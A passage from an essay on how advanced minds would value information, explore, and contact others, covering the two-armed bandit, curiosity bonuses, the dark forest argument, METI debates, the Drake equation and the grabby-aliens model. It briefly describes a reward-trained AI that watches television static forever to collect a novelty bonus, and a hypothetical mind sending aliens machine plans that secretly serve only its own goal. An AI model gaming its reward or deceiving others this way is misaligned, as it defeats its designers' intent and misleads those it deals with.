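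Information can also be harmful if an agent has to act on it. Suppose the mind with the 80 per cent telescope had built a machine that automatically mined the second planet after any favourable report. At 5 per cent odds, its expected payoff would fall from 60 to about 50. Agents without definite probabilities face a related problem, and a mind looking at something completely unfamiliar may well be such an agent. Bradley and Steele argued in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) that Good's theorem does not extend to these agents under plausible rules for choosing. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) examines a cautious agent that judges each plan by its worst expected result over a range of probabilities. Free information may make this agent worse off, but only if it can't commit itself to ignoring what it learns.

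Other agents may also treat a mind differently because of what it knows. Gallow illustrates this with a decision he calls Pay for Ignorance. An infallible predictor has analysed the program of a mind that wants only paperclips. The mind first decides whether to hand over 90 paperclips, and then whether to hand over one more. The predictor gave the mind 100 paperclips in advance if it foresaw that the mind would hand over the extra one. The mind learns what the predictor foresaw unless it hands over the 90.

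Suppose the mind follows evidential decision theory, which means it picks the act it would be gladdest to learn it had chosen. If it knows the prediction, it also knows whether it has the 100 paperclips, so it sees no point in giving up another one. The predictor will have foreseen this, so the mind ends up with nothing. If it doesn't know the prediction, it hands over the one paperclip, because doing so is a sure sign that it received the 100. The mind therefore gives up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction, which it could have learned without giving up any, and ends up with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9. A mind that could make the best plan at the start and stick to it would refuse to give up the 90, hand over the one and keep 99.

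Gallow says he could make the same points with causal decision theory, which considers only what an act would cause. The problem doesn't require a perfect predictor, which would be far-fetched. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that Good's guarantee doesn't hold in games where an agent's acts change how likely the various states of the world are. For example, an alien neighbour might ignore a planet that knew nothing of it but attack one whose astronomers were about to find it, so a better telescope could endanger a mind on that planet.

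### When a good learner gives up

The mind discussed so far looks once and then chooses. More often, a mind learns by trying things, and has to give up a known reward each time it tries something new. Statisticians study this trade-off between exploring and exploiting with the two-armed bandit, an imaginary slot machine with two levers.

Suppose the left lever always yields 60, while the right lever yields either 100 or nothing on each pull. A mind thinks the right lever is equally likely to yield 100 on 80 per cent of pulls or on 20 per cent. It therefore expects 50 from a first pull of the right lever, 10 less than from the left. But if the 80 per cent rate turns out to be the true one, the mind can collect an average of 80 per pull from then on.

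Whether the mind should try the right lever depends on how patient it is. If each later pull counts half as much as the one before, it should never pull the right lever. If each counts 90 per cent as much, it should try the right lever but return to the left one as soon as failures outnumber successes. At 99 per cent, it should keep pulling the right lever until there have been three more failures than successes.

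Once the mind returns to the left lever, it learns nothing more about the right one, so it has no reason to switch back and stops exploring for good. Sometimes this is a mistake. Even if the right lever is generous, the mind that values each pull at 90 per cent of the last has a 25 per cent chance of abandoning it after early bad luck. For the more patient mind, the chance is about 1.6 per cent. Stopping was still reasonable for both, because on the evidence they had, they could expect to lose more than they gained by going on. A civilisation whose first few probes found only barren rock might give up for the same reason, even if the next probe would have found life.

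The example assumes that the levers never change. A planet that is lifeless today may have inhabitants in a billion years, so a mind that cares about inhabitants has a reason to check again now and then. A patient mind with many choices left should also explore more than one that expects to make only a few.

### Wanting to know for its own sake

Engineers who train AI systems by reward face a practical version of this problem. If rewards are rare, a system may settle into a habit before it finds any. One remedy is to add a bonus for encountering something new, which researchers call intrinsic motivation. The bonus might be large when the system predicts the next observation badly and small when it predicts well, which steers the system toward what it cannot yet predict.

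A system that is rewarded when its predictions are wrong may watch television static forever. Static is impossible to predict, so the system keeps collecting the reward without learning anything.

The computer scientist Laurent Orseau has designed agents whose only goal is knowledge. They resemble the scholar, and one was the agent that had no use for the delusion box. Early versions sought observations they thought improbable, so in a world with real randomness they could have got stuck watching static. Orseau and two colleagues later described an agent that values observations by how much it expects them to reveal about which theory of the world is true, so it would soon lose interest in the television.

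Information theory gives one way to measure what such a mind gains. If the scholar thinks there is an even chance of life on a planet, finding out gives it one bit of information. If it thinks the chance is 5 per cent, finding out gives it about 0.29 bits on average. That is a drop of about seven-tenths, whereas the same change in the odds cut the value of looking by nine-tenths in the mining example. The scholar would also want to look even if it had no use for the planet, with or without life.

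How far the scholar explores depends on what kind of knowledge it wants. If it wants only the laws of nature, it may learn most of what it needs in its own laboratories, and it will have nothing left to find out once it is sure of the right theory. If it wants every particular fact, down to the position of each pebble on each moon, it will never finish and will have to go almost everywhere.

Curiosity may be useful even to minds that don't value knowledge for its own sake. Lane argues in *Self-Preservation and Information* that any complex system needs curiosity to survive in a real environment, because nobody can tell in advance which facts will matter. For example, George de Mestral invented Velcro after burdock seeds clung to his socks and coat, and perhaps nobody would have thought of it on a planet without hooked seeds.

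This is a good reason to expect curiosity in creatures that evolved, since they could hardly calculate the value of each fact before seeking it. A designed mind could also notice that facts that seemed useless had often turned out to be useful, and set aside some resources for collecting more. But it would need an unfinished task that the facts could help with. The paperclip maker has nothing left to invent, but a pi calculator might learn from an alien seed how to build a faster computer.

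### Would aliens explore?

In his plan for an interstellar network, Hippke assumes that "a relevant fraction" of alien civilisations wish to explore the universe. He admits that we don't know how peculiarly human our curiosity is, but points out that most animals are curious and that scarce resources drive all known breeding life to explore and to fill every available niche. He adds that explorers would also benefit from watching how other species solve their problems.

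The argument from scarcity is partly about expansion, since an animal that is short of food explores to find more. It also covers only life that breeds, which leaves out a single designed mind. The sea squirt shows that a creature can evolve to explore for part of its life and then stop.

Still, Hippke needs only a few curious civilisations, because he is asking whether there might be probes for astronomers to find. His assumption seems reasonable for evolved species, some of which would presumably keep their curiosity. He doesn't claim that every advanced mind would explore, and his assumption doesn't support that claim.

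Lane argues for a much stronger claim, that aliens would search for inhabited planets and watch them in secret. Like Bostrom, he expects any civilisation to want safety and resources. He thinks it would get its materials around its own star, because bringing them from another would not be worth the effort. But it could compress information and send it home with little effort. In his view, other civilisations would be both the most serious threat to a society that had mastered natural disasters and its richest source of new facts.

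Lane imagines a civilisation with two factions, the Defenders, who care mainly about safety, and the Explorers, who want to satisfy their curiosity. Both would vote to search the galaxy. Self-replicating probes travelling at an average of 1 per cent of light speed could spread through the galaxy's disc from near its centre in about 5 million years. They would examine the planets around them and send more probes to the ones worth watching. Lane expects this observation to last a very long time, and compares it to Jane Goodall's 60-year study of chimpanzees.

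This gives even the homebody a reason to explore, which improves on arguments that start from curiosity. Its weak point is the assumption that probes make their owner safer. Suppose a homebody values its present situation at 100 and believes there is a 2 per cent chance that an unseen rival will destroy it. If watching the neighbours from close by would halve that risk, watching is worth 1 point. But if there is also a 2 per cent chance that a captured probe will lead an enemy home, sending probes does more harm than good. Lane recognises that a probe might give away its makers' location. He calls telescopes the safest way to gather information, so a frightened mind might use nothing else. Any warning would also be useless unless the mind could fight or flee.

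Lane also dismisses material resources too quickly. The pi calculator could build its computers at another star and send back only the digits, so it wouldn't need to bring the star's matter home. Information would be one of several reasons for it to send a probe, and probably not the main one.

He goes further and concludes that aliens are probably active on or near the Earth now. He thinks the lack of conclusive evidence barely counts against this, because they would be so good at hiding. His hypothesis predicts that astronomers will find neither deliberate beacons nor widespread colonies, but they would also find neither in an empty galaxy. The case for gathering information doesn't depend on aliens being here, and is more believable without that claim.

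### How much a mind can learn at home

Some exploration requires no observation. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem also covers learning by pure thought, as long as the agent expects the change in its beliefs to be an improvement. The pi calculator might gain more by developing better algorithms than by looking at stars.

Telescopes can replace some of the probes, too. Suppose again that there are two planets, with even odds on the second. If a telescope is right 80 per cent of the time, a probe sent after its report is still worth 12 if the report was favourable and 8 if it wasn't. Both exceed the 5 it takes to send the probe, so the mind should send it either way. If the telescope is right 95 per cent of the time, the probe is worth only 3 or 2, and the mind should not send it. As its telescopes improve, a mind has less reason to visit places to learn facts that telescopes can show it.

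Hippke thinks that very large telescopes could detect sunlight glinting off an alien ocean and tell forest from savannah. They would be much less useful for studying plate tectonics, which may affect whether a planet can support life, so the scholar would eventually have to send a probe. The homebody could probably learn most of what it needs from a distance, since large industries give off heat, though it might miss an enemy that was hiding.

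Even the scholar might skip most stars at first. Hippke estimates that anywhere from one in a million stars to all of them would be worth a probe, and thinks that between one in ten and one in a hundred is more realistic. At one in a million, the galaxy would have about 200,000 targets, typically some 290 light years apart. A probe moving at 1 per cent of light speed would take 29,000 years to travel between two of them. Before launch, a mind that discounted the future by one part in ten thousand each year would value the probe's report at about a twentieth of the same report received today.

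## Whether a mind would want to communicate with others

A mind can study its neighbours without ever communicating with them. Bostrom names five kinds of convergent instrumental goal, and contact with other minds is not among them. The five are staying alive, keeping one's final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources.

Bostrom's list of convergent instrumental goals omits communication, which seems reasonable, since a goal on the list has to serve a wide range of final goals. Energy qualifies fairly easily, because a joule does the same work for anyone who has it. The value of contact depends on who receives the message, since one neighbour might respond with help and another with an attack. If minds do converge on seeking contact, it will be because contact helps them get something else that is on the list.

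### What contact could bring

A mind might communicate to gain knowledge. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, suggest that an older civilisation might explain its science or advise others on how to avoid technological catastrophe. But a mind can learn a lot by eavesdropping or sending hidden probes, and asking is slow. The radio engineer Zaitsev, in *The SETI Paradox*, quotes the astrophysicist V. F. Shvartsman, who said that people do not transmit to gain knowledge, because a reply typically comes several thousand years after the message.

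Trade is another possible benefit. Information is easier to move between stars than matter, and a seller of information keeps a copy. Hippke imagines a virtual visit to a cave exhibition on Alpha Centauri as a valuable trading good. How much the parties could exchange depends on their equipment. At one bit per second, a book takes about 90 days to send and a genome about 250 years. At a billion bits per second, the contents of a human brain would take 90 days.

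In Wolfram Science's *Practical arguments*, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram doubts that advanced minds would have much worth exchanging. A mind that knows the fundamental laws of physics can in principle compute everything that is possible. Some computations have no shortcut, so a mind could save work by getting the results from another that has already done them. But Wolfram expects it to gain far more by building smaller components than by collaborating with even millions of other civilisations. Making components 100 times smaller in every direction would fit a million times as many into the same space, which is as good as finding a million equal partners.

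Wolfram's argument is a good one while components can still shrink. Once a pi calculator has made its components as small as physics allows, it can speed up only by getting more matter or finding partners. The argument also covers only what can be computed. A mind cannot work out what happened on a particular planet from the laws of physics, so the scholar would still want to trade for that planet's history.

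Cheating is harder to punish at a distance. Suppose two minds 50 light years apart regularly send each other information. If one stops, the other will not notice for 50 years. If the other then stops too, the cheat will keep receiving information until 100 years after it stopped sending any. A mind that discounts the future by 3 per cent a year values anything it loses after that at only about a twentieth of its full worth. Still, sending information takes so little effort that a cheat would save very little, so patient minds might keep trading.

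Contact might also let minds coordinate. Two minds racing for the same territory could both do better by agreeing on a border, but they would have difficulty enforcing it. Baum and colleagues note that long delays would make both wars and peaceful alliances hard to organise.

A mind might also want to influence what others do. McConnell (2021), in *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!*, considers messages that contain computer programs, perhaps complex enough to produce a form of consciousness when run. Such a program could answer the receiver's questions without a delay of centuries. It could also serve its sender's goals. For example, a mind that wanted only to calculate pi might send plans for a computer that seemed useful but only calculated pi. This would be a kind of expansion at the speed of light, using almost no resources, but it would work only if someone built the machine.

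### Listening, replying and broadcasting

A mind can listen for others without revealing itself. Replying reveals it to a mind it already knows something about, while anyone within range can detect a broadcast.

Suppose there is one unknown mind within range. Contact is worth 10 if that mind is friendly and costs 1,000 if it is hostile, and sending a message costs 0.1. If p is the probability that the listener is friendly, broadcasting pays only if

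10p − 1,000(1 − p) − 0.1 > 0

so p has to be above about 0.990. Making the transmission free would hardly change this, because the threshold depends mostly on how much worse a hostile listener is than a friendly one is good. If a hostile listener cost only 100, the threshold would be about 0.91.

Listening is much easier to justify. If the loss from running a receiver is also 0.1, listening is worthwhile whenever there is more than a 1 per cent chance of hearing something worth 10. The main danger is in what the listener does with the message. Baum and colleagues mention messages that act like computer viruses or persuade the listener to build a dangerous device. Hippke cites his own earlier work for the claim that nobody could reliably make an alien message safe.

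Replying can make sense even when broadcasting does not, because another mind's choice to broadcast can be evidence that it is friendly. Suppose 90 per cent of minds are friendly, and that this is too few to justify broadcasting. If 20 per cent of friendly minds broadcast and only 1 per cent of hostile ones do, a mind that broadcasts is about 99.4 per cent likely to be friendly, and replying is worthwhile. If 5 per cent of hostile minds broadcast as bait, that likelihood falls to about 97.3 per cent, and the listener should stay silent. Zaitsev argues that nobody could tell a peaceful civilisation's message from that of an aggressive one in disguise, so a policy of answering only peaceful civilisations would mean never answering.

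### Everyone listens and nobody sends

If every mind reasons like this, all of them will listen and none will send. Zaitsev calls this the SETI paradox: "Searching is meaningless if no one feels the need to transmit". He proposes adding a term to the Drake equation for the fraction of civilisations able to send messages that deliberately do so. Humans had run about 100 search programmes, listening for several years in total, but had transmitted for only 37 hours. *Rationale for METI* (2011) repeats an earlier suggestion by Zaitsev and two colleagues that each civilisation's own experts may have frightened it out of transmitting, so that all of them only listen.

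A civilisation that wants to communicate may go unheard, even though a single one that wants to expand is enough to fill a galaxy with probes. Probes copy themselves and go on to other stars, while a transmitter reaches only the stars it points at, and only while it runs. Suppose five civilisations in the galaxy each transmit to a million stars chosen at random. The chance that any of them is aiming at a particular star is only about one in 40,000. Most listeners could therefore hear nothing even if a few minds were eager to talk.

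### The dark forest

The science-fiction writer Liu Cixin, whom Lane quotes, compares the universe to a dark forest full of armed hunters, each of whom shoots any other life he finds. On this view, no mind can be sure that a distant neighbour is harmless. Even a weak neighbour might become dangerous, because its technology could advance enormously before a response reached it. Talking might show whether the neighbour is harmless, but it would also reveal the speaker's location, which the neighbour could pass on to someone stronger. The safest policy is therefore to stay silent and destroy anyone who reveals their presence.

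Lane cites a game-theoretic analysis by Yasser, which finds that this policy can be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Lane also argues that if a single powerful civilisation acts this way, all the others are living in a dark forest whether they believe it or not. But he thinks a civilisation would usually watch its neighbours before destroying them.

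Whether the hunter should shoot depends on two risks, and it has no good way to measure either. One is the chance, q, that a neighbour will destroy the hunter if left alone. The other is the chance, r, that attacking will lead to the hunter's destruction. An attack powerful enough to ruin a planet might be visible to other hunters, who could trace it back, and survivors might retaliate. Leaving aside the effort involved, the hunter should shoot only if q is greater than r. If q is 2 per cent, it should shoot when r is 1 per cent but not when r is 3 per cent.

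Lane supports decisive action by quoting Dick Cheney, the former US vice-president, who said that a 1 per cent chance of al-Qaeda getting a nuclear weapon should be treated as a certainty when deciding how to respond. But a hunter that treated every 1 per cent risk this way would also have to treat retaliation as certain, which would be a strong reason not to shoot.

Distance makes both risks harder to judge. In *Reworking the SETI Paradox*, Cortellesi (2020) imagines aliens 1,000 light years away receiving a message from Earth. By then humans might have died out, or they might be settling the nearest twenty star systems. Lane takes this uncertainty as a reason to act early. It is also a reason to hold back, since a weapon aimed at Earth might leave angry survivors in twenty other systems.

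Silence may also come too late. Baum and colleagues point out that radio signals have been leaking from the Earth for about a century and can't be recalled. The gases in the Earth's atmosphere have been evidence of life for far longer. If hunters attack any planet where they detect life, staying off the radio will not protect its inhabitants.

The dark forest argument gives a cautious mind a reason not to broadcast, but a much weaker reason to attack. Even the reason not to broadcast is weaker if others could already have noticed the mind.

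### Should humans send messages?

After astronomers sent the Arecibo message in 1974, the Nobel laureate Martin Ryle protested that any alien creatures might be "malevolent or hungry". In 1989 the International Academy of Astronautics declared that nobody should reply to an alien signal before international consultations. People have kept transmitting. Cortellesi counts 16 messages to 26 targets by 2020. In October 2017, researchers near Tromsø in Norway beamed a coded message towards a faint star with a potentially habitable planet, according to Universe Today's *Language in the Cosmos II*.

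Opponents of sending messages to aliens say that a few enthusiasts are taking a risk on everyone's behalf. Cortellesi recounts that the physicist Stephen Hawking thought humans should first become more advanced, technically and ethically. John Gertz compared the senders to someone who releases anthrax, and wants governments to ban deliberate signals stronger than a television broadcast. Opponents also argue that aliens cannot detect the Earth's stray radio signals, and that these signals will fade as more traffic moves to cables and directed satellite links.

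Supporters reply that the Earth is already easy to find. Zaitsev points to the dozens of American and Russian military radars that have run day and night since the early 1970s. Cortellesi adds industrial gases and city lights, and thinks a deliberate message differs from these only in degree. He also says that if humans are too immature for contact, as Hawking thought, they should stop listening as well. This doesn't follow, because people who detect a distant signal can take as long as they like to decide what to do, but a message can't be taken back once it is sent.

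Already being visible does not by itself make sending a message worthwhile. In the broadcasting example, suppose the listener has a 90 per cent chance of finding the Earth without a message. Sending one adds only a tenth of the possible benefit and a tenth of the possible harm, so it is still worthwhile only if the probability that the listener is friendly is above about 0.991.

Supporters have a better argument if friendly aliens are waiting for an invitation and hostile ones are not. Baum and colleagues suggest that neighbours might have noticed our radio leakage but be waiting for a deliberate message before answering. The message would then bring the full 10 from a friendly listener but add only 100 to the expected loss from a hostile one, so the threshold would fall to about 0.91, which is still high. Nobody knows whether aliens would behave this way.

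Friendliness may not be enough, either. Baum and colleagues divide possible contacts into beneficial, neutral and harmful ones, and the divisions do not simply follow the aliens' intentions:

- Contact could benefit humans if they merely learned that aliens exist, if the aliens helped them, or if an attack failed and left them alien technology to study.
- It could be neutral if the aliens went unnoticed, sent only dull messages, or invited humans into a galactic club whose entry requirements were beyond them.
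- It could do harm if the aliens were selfish, but also if they brought a disease by accident or demoralised humans by being so far ahead. Aliens who cared about everyone equally might even destroy humans to make room for more lives, or to protect other civilisations from them.

Baum and colleagues give no probabilities, and say that their long list of harmful scenarios does not mean harm is likely. But even a small risk of accidents matters when the possible loss is so large. Suppose one friendly contact in 100 accidentally did 1,000 units of harm and the other 99 each brought 10 units of benefit. Friendly contact would then do slightly more harm than good on average, so broadcasting would not be worthwhile even if the listener were certain to be friendly.

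If people do send messages, Baum and colleagues advise them to begin with simple mathematics. They also advise against including information about human biology, which could help an enemy design a weapon, and against giving the impression that humans are expanding rapidly.

### Would they understand each other?

Contact is worth little if neither side can understand the other. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the AI pioneer Minsky (1985) argued that humans and aliens could converse if the aliens wanted to cooperate. Every mind has limited time, space and materials, so he expected evolving minds to develop similar ways of managing these limits. He thought such minds would need symbols for objects, causes and goals, and would break hard problems into easier ones.

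Minsky also argued that some ideas have no simple alternatives. He and his student Daniel Bobrow explored the simplest possible Turing machines, which are sets of rules for reading and changing a string of symbols. Among the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their input, and most soon repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by lengthening a string of symbols one symbol at a time. Minsky concluded that any mind that searches through simple processes will discover counting long before it finds anything that is merely similar.

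Arithmetic is also very hard to alter. As a schoolboy, Minsky tried to invent numbers with three signs instead of plus and minus, but each attempt either gave wrong answers or ended up with no signs at all. It is also impossible to remove the number 4 and keep the rest of arithmetic as it was. Minsky thought this was why people with very different minds can agree perfectly about numbers, and why aliens could too.

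Minsky calls his arguments "very weak" and answers several imaginary critics. One suggests that aliens might see whole scenes at once without dividing them into objects. Minsky replies that 50 features can combine in about a quadrillion ways, so a mind that did not group features together would never see the same thing twice and could not learn from experience. This is a convincing reason to expect aliens to group features in some way, but they might do it quite differently from humans.

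The experiment with Turing machines has a similar limitation. Which programs count as simple depends partly on the machine that runs them, and an alien brain might find different things simple. It would probably still develop counting early, since keeping track of several things is useful to almost any mind, but other ideas are less certain to develop early. Minsky expected his principle to fail for complicated ideas, which can vary in many ways. He also accepted that we might be unable to communicate with minds that had evolved far beyond ours, though they might still keep track of time and space in a way we could recognise.

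He hoped that shared ideas would extend to trade. But a deal also requires promises, which are much more complicated than numbers. Two minds could agree on arithmetic and still misjudge each other's intentions. Lane cites research on tit-for-tat, the strategy of treating others as they last treated you. It found that a single misunderstanding could set off endless retaliation.

A receiver might not recognise a message as one. In *Showing Off to the Universe*, Wolfram considers sending an elaborate pattern generated by simple rules to impress aliens, but many natural systems follow similar rules and make equally elaborate patterns. Cortellesi is more hopeful, since a transmission can reveal that its sender has technology even if nobody can read it. That would satisfy a mind that wants only to be noticed, but a mind that wants to trade would also need its message to be understood.

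### Wanting to be heard

None of the four example minds wants contact for its own sake, but other minds might. In *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, Zaitsev distinguishes transmitting to attract an answer from transmitting to tell others that they are not alone. He thinks contact will be possible only if intelligent beings feel a "missionary need" to spread this news. A mind with that goal would not need a reply, so long delays would matter less to it than to a mind that wanted to trade.

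A mind that wanted to communicate would still have to weigh the danger. In the broadcasting example, if there is a 90 per cent chance that the listener is friendly, sending has an expected value of −91.1. The mind would therefore have to value being heard at more than 91.1 to send the message, over nine times what it could gain from a friendly listener.

Social species might evolve minds that want to communicate, and engineers could build such minds deliberately, but neither possibility implies that every advanced mind would want to. Wolfram expects aliens to differ from one another as humans do, so at least some would choose to send signals. He also remarks that very few of the billions of people on Earth choose to explore life in the deep ocean.

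A mind that knows it is about to die has less reason to fear being found, because a hostile listener who arrived after its death could not harm it. It might therefore leave a beacon running. But it would never receive an answer, so it would have a reason to build the beacon only if it cared what others learned after it was gone.

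## What the absence of visible aliens says about motives

Astronomers have found no beacon, no probe and no clear sign of engineering around another star. Some people conclude that there are no aliens, and others that there are many who don't want to spread. Haqq-Misra and Baum set out the usual argument for the first conclusion, which is that if aliens existed, they would probably be here, and if they were here, we would probably have seen them. The argument is not logically valid if those steps are only probable, but the lack of evidence can still make some explanations more likely than others.

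### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An astronomer starts with a 50 per cent chance that no other civilisation has arisen near enough for its expansion to be visible by now. She gives a 40 per cent chance that such civilisations have arisen and at least one expands, and a 10 per cent chance that they have arisen and none expands. If no civilisation expands, she is certain to see no sign of expansion. If at least one does, she thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that people would have missed it.

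To update, she multiplies each prior probability by the chance of a silent sky, then divides by the total, 0.62:

| Possibility | Prior | Chance of a silent sky | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No others in range | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Others, at least one expanding | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Others, none expanding | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

If we have neighbours, the chance that none of them expands has risen from 20 per cent to 83 per cent (0.10 out of 0.12), so the silence is strong evidence about what they do. But the most likely explanation is still that we have no neighbours. In that case the silence is not evidence about motives, because the sky would be silent even if every advanced mind wanted to expand.

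The result depends heavily on how rare she initially thought civilisations were. If she had started with only a 10 per cent chance of having no neighbours, and split the rest in the same four-to-one ratio, she would end up at 57 per cent for neighbours that don't expand and 32 per cent for no neighbours. The result also depends on how easily people could miss an expander. With the original priors but a 50 per cent chance of missing one, the probability that neighbours, if there are any, all stay at home rises only from 20 to 33 per cent.

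Even the 83 per cent is about the neighbours as a group, and one that expanded would be enough to fill a galaxy. If there were two, each with an even chance of expanding, both would stay at home a quarter of the time. If there were 1,000, all of them would be more likely than not to stay only if each had less than about a 0.07 per cent chance of expanding. They might also stay because they can't travel between stars, even if they want to. Silence is therefore evidence about motives only if civilisations are common and interstellar travel is possible.

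### How rare other minds might be

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that nobody should have been confident of having neighbours in the first place. They start from the Drake equation:

N = R × f<sub>p</sub> × n<sub>e</sub> × f<sub>l</sub> × f<sub>i</sub> × f<sub>c</sub> × L

N is the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, and R is the number of stars that form each year. The next two factors are the fraction of stars with planets and the number of Earth-like planets around each of those stars. The three after that are the fraction of Earth-like planets where life begins, the fraction of planets with life where intelligence evolves, and the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the number of years they stay detectable.

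Most people who use the Drake equation choose a single value for each factor, as if they knew it. Sandberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simplified equation of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Taking the middle value, 0.1, for all nine gives each star a one in a billion chance of having a civilisation. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10<sup>−44</sup>. But if a computer repeatedly draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time. This is because several factors are quite often low together, which makes a civilisation unlikely even among 100 billion stars.

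They did the same for the real equation in two ways. First, they drew each factor from the values that other writers had published, and found a 30 per cent chance that humans are alone in the galaxy and a 10 per cent chance that they are alone in the observable universe. When they used their own judgement of what scientists know, the chances rose to 52 and 38 per cent. The second method still gave an average of 27 million civilisations in the galaxy, because a few draws produced enormous numbers, but the median was 0.32.

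Most of the uncertainty is about how life begins. Sandberg and colleagues assume a median of one origin of life per habitable planet, but with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Even when they set every other factor to the most optimistic published value, they still find a 41 per cent chance that humans are alone in the galaxy.

They then updated these chances on several kinds of silence, one at a time:

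| Evidence | Chance that humans are alone in the galaxy | Chance that they are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at 1,000 stars studied | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilisation using a whole galaxy's energy, in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No settlers have reached our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

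The searches of nearby stars hardly change the estimate, so they are weak evidence about whether anyone wants to communicate. The table provides even less evidence about exploration, since none of these searches would detect a small probe that looked around and left. Only the lack of settlers changes the estimate much, but the formula behind that row assumes the motive in dispute, namely that every civilisation will settle the galaxy if it has time. If most civilisations stay at home, the lack of settlers is much weaker evidence about how many there are.

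Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the absence of visible aliens mostly suggests that life is rare, and is weak evidence about how long civilisations last or whether they can travel. They reach this conclusion partly because they started out so uncertain about how common life is. Motives enter the Drake equation through the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable, which they let range only from 1 to 100 per cent. They accept that their conclusion could change if this fraction were radically uncertain. Someone who thought that perhaps only one intelligent species in a billion would ever do anything visible should treat the absence as evidence about motives too.

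The chance that we are alone also depends on how seriously we take very low estimates of how often life arises. De Visscher left most of them out, because nobody could test a theory that life is too rare to expect even one case in the observable universe. In his base case, the chance that the observable universe contains no detectable intelligence was 0.13 per cent. It rose to about 70 per cent when he tried much lower values for how often life arises. The wider range seems fairer, because being hard to test is a poor reason to think a theory false.

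Life appeared soon after the Earth became habitable, which some people take as evidence that it starts easily. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) concludes that this early start does not rule out pessimistic estimates of how common life is. However rare life is, anyone asking about it must live on a planet where it began.

### Expanders too fast to see coming

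Even if humans are alone in their galaxy, expanding civilisations may exist in others. In a 2021 paper, Hanson and colleagues modelled a simple kind of loud civilisation, which they call "grabby". Grabby civilisations expand in every direction at the same speed and last until another one displaces them. The model has three parameters: how steeply the chance of one arising increases with time, how often they arise overall, and how fast they expand.

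The steepness comes from a theory that evolution has to get through several "hard steps", each so improbable that it would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are n hard steps, the chance of completing them all within a time T is proportional to T<sup>n</sup>. Cancer researchers use the same formula for the mutations a cell needs to become cancerous.

On planets that complete all n steps in time, each step takes about as long on average as the time left over at the end, so the habitable period divides into n + 1 parts of about equal average length. The Earth should be habitable to complex life for about 5.4 billion years in all, with 1.1 billion still to go. If 1.1 billion years is a typical part, n is about 3.9. If the roughly 0.4 billion years that life took to appear is typical, n is about 12.5. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a middle estimate and treat anything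 from 3 to 12 as plausible.

If the chance of a planet producing advanced life rises with the sixth power of the time it stays habitable (n = 6), a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. About 95 per cent of stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of 2,000. Most advanced life should therefore appear in the distant future, and humans seem to be surprisingly early. Hanson and colleagues explain this by arguing that if grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, a species like ours can arise only before they do.

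"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates how often grabby civilisations arise by treating today's date as a random draw from the dates at which such civilisations begin. The estimate doesn't require humans to become grabby, just as someone on a strange planet could estimate its gravity from how high she thinks she could jump, without jumping.

Hanson and colleagues infer that grabby civilisations, if they exist, travel at more than half the speed of light, because we see none. If they expanded slowly, the regions they controlled should typically look much larger in our sky than the full moon. If they expand at close to the speed of light, they arrive soon after they first become visible. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, a civilisation that sets out from a billion light years away at half the speed of light is visible for a billion years before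 it gets here. At 99 per cent of light speed, it is visible for only about 10 million years.

By their estimates, such civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. If this is right, seeing no aliens is weak evidence against distant expanding civilisations. The 5 per cent in the worked example is reasonable for our own galaxy but would be far too low for the universe as a whole.

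The model also links the motive to expand with how rare civilisations are. Suppose one civilisation in every R becomes grabby. With six hard steps, R would have to be over 10,000 before we should expect one other civilisation ever to have existed in our galaxy. For one to be active there now, R would have to be over 10 million, if civilisations last a million years. If nearly every advanced mind would expand and could, R would be close to 1, and other civilisations would be extremely rare. In a Twitter poll by one member of the team, people's guesses about humanity's prospects put R at about 2.5. At that value, the expected number of other civilisations in our galaxy's whole past is less than 1/4,000.

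All this depends on humans being early, which critics can dispute in several ways. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) questions whether the hard steps existed. Based on how life and the Earth's surface changed together, it proposes that creatures like humans were a more predictable result of evolution than the model allows. If there were few or no hard steps, the chance of advanced life would rise less steeply with time, and the date when humans appeared might need no special explanation.

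Humans would also be less early if advanced life rarely arose around M dwarfs, the small, dim stars that last the longest. Brewer and colleagues conclude that life around these stars may be uncommon, though it could continue far into the future. Hanson and colleagues argue that such suggestions remove the puzzle of why humans are so early only if M dwarfs are almost completely lifeless. They think this unlikely because life might take many paths besides Earth's, such as arising on ocean worlds, where most of the problems with M dwarfs matter little.

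We can also learn only a limited amount from one date. Brewer and colleagues imagine a woman who has spent her whole life in a cell and knows that she was born in Wales, but not whether Wales or the United States has more people. If she starts by treating every split of the population as equally likely, her own birth should raise the chance that Wales is larger from 50 to 75 per cent. Her reasoning would be correct, even though the United States has more people. The date of humanity's appearance is also a single observation, so the grabby model's predictions deserve less confidence than their precision suggests.

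### Looking for waste heat

One assumption of the grabby model is that expansion is easy to see, and waste heat is the main reason to think so. A civilisation that captures starlight has to get rid of the energy afterwards, normally as infrared radiation. The Ĝ survey looked for this radiation in about 100,000 galaxies. Sandberg and colleagues report that the survey found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85 per cent of the starlight, and only a few in which the figure could be above 50 per cent.

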